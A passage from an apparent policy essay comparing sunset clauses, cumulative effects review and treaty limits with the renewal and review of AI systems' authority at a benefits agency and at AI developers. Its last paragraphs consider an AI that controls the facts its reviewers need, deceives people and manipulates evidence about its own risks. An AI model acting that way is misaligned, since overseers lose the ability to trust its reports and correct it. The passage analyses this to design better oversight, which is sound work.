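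Reviewers often fail to assess cumulative effects. McCold and Holman (1995) examined 89 American environmental assessments and found that only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, nearly half of them without evidence for their conclusions. Cooper and Sheate (2002) studied 50 British environmental impact statements and found that about half mentioned cumulative effects, but only 18% discussed them.

In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), Duinker and Greig argue that the main fault is asking each project's developer to assess cumulative effects. A mining company seeking a permit has little information about its neighbours' plans, no power over them, and every reason to present its own share of the effects as negligible. Reviewers also tend to treat the already damaged landscape as the starting point. Duinker and Greig would have public bodies assess whole regions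 instead. Managers at the benefits agency who want the next grant of authority have the same conflict of interest as the mining company.

Even a good review may not change an agency's decision. The US Supreme Court has long held that the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to consider environmental harm but not to avoid it. In 2025 the court also ruled that an agency needn't study the effects of separate projects that its decision might encourage. That same year, the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations that had required agencies to review cumulative effects.

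In Canada, a stronger rule eventually limited development that had been approved through hundreds of separate permits. The Blueberry River First Nations argued that British Columbia had approved so many wells, roads and logging sites on their territory that they could no longer hunt and trap there as an 1899 treaty had promised. In *Yahey v British Columbia* (2021), the province's Supreme Court agreed. It didn't have to find any one permit unlawful, because it compared their combined effect with the treaty's promise. The court barred further approvals that would add to the breach, but gave the two sides six months to negotiate first. In 2023 they agreed on limits to new disturbance. Much of the land had already changed by the time of the decision, but the court could still set a limit because it had the treaty as a baseline and the power to block new approvals.

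### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

| Device | Who controlled renewal or change | If nobody acted | Was there still an alternative? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Anthropic's board | Training would stop | Yes, older models | Withdrawn before it applied |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | OpenAI | Safeguards would still be required | Yes, older models | Slower, restricted release |
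| EU treaty ratification | Every member state | No new transfer | Yes, national institutions | Delays and exemptions |
| PATRIOT Act expiry dates | Congress | Power would lapse | Yes, ordinary warrants | Mostly renewed, later narrowed |
| US national emergencies | The president | Power would lapse | Often, ordinary laws | Renewed for decades |
| Cumulative effects review | Usually the developer or permitting agency | No permit until the review was done | Yes, refusing the project | Often done poorly |

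Stopping by default evidently isn't enough. It did little to restrain presidents, who could renew their own powers with a signature, or Anthropic, which could rewrite its own promise. It worked better in Europe, where each country could refuse and none could change the rule alone. The benefits agency should therefore worry at least as much about who can renew a grant of authority as about when it expires.

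Going back was also easy where legislators let a power lapse. Canadian police had hardly used the powers they lost, and American investigators still had ordinary warrants. An agency without caseworkers has no such fallback, so these lapses are poor evidence that it would let its AI's authority expire. The sample is also small and, like the sample of withdrawn algorithms, biased towards controversial cases.

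The comparisons are weakest on speed, because AI can change a great deal within a single review period. The PATRIOT Act's first expiry date was set four years ahead. A four-year grant of authority to AI made in September 2023 would run until September 2027. When Anthropic wrote its first policy that month, its models were essentially chat programs, but by February 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. Full environmental impact statements in the United States took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, while Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years.

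Shorter intervals solve only part of this problem. Anthropic stopped testing every three months because that left too little time for good tests, but it found that longer studies described models it had already surpassed. A board may know almost nothing about the latest version of the agency's AI if it reviews the system every six months, and may be judging a system that no longer exists if it waits four years. The agency could instead keep the same version in use until the review ends, which is much easier for an agency than for a developer racing its competitors.

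The delegates in the older cases also had less influence over their reviewers than an AI could have. A river cannot influence the report on its pollution. The European Commission does argue for more European powers, but national officials can read its arguments and employ their own lawyers to answer them. American intelligence agencies came closer to what an AI might do, since they controlled most of the facts that Congress needed. Their secret came out because someone who worked with the system objected and copied the documents. An agency whose AI does most of the work will employ fewer people who could do that.

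Anthropic raises this danger in its 2026 policy. It says AI systems might come to do much of the research used to assess their own risks, and might be good at deceiving people. If so, it says, reviewers would have to consider whether AI had manipulated much of the key evidence. If a few caseworkers at the benefits agency decided claims without AI every year, as suggested earlier, the agency's board would have some evidence that the AI hadn't prepared.
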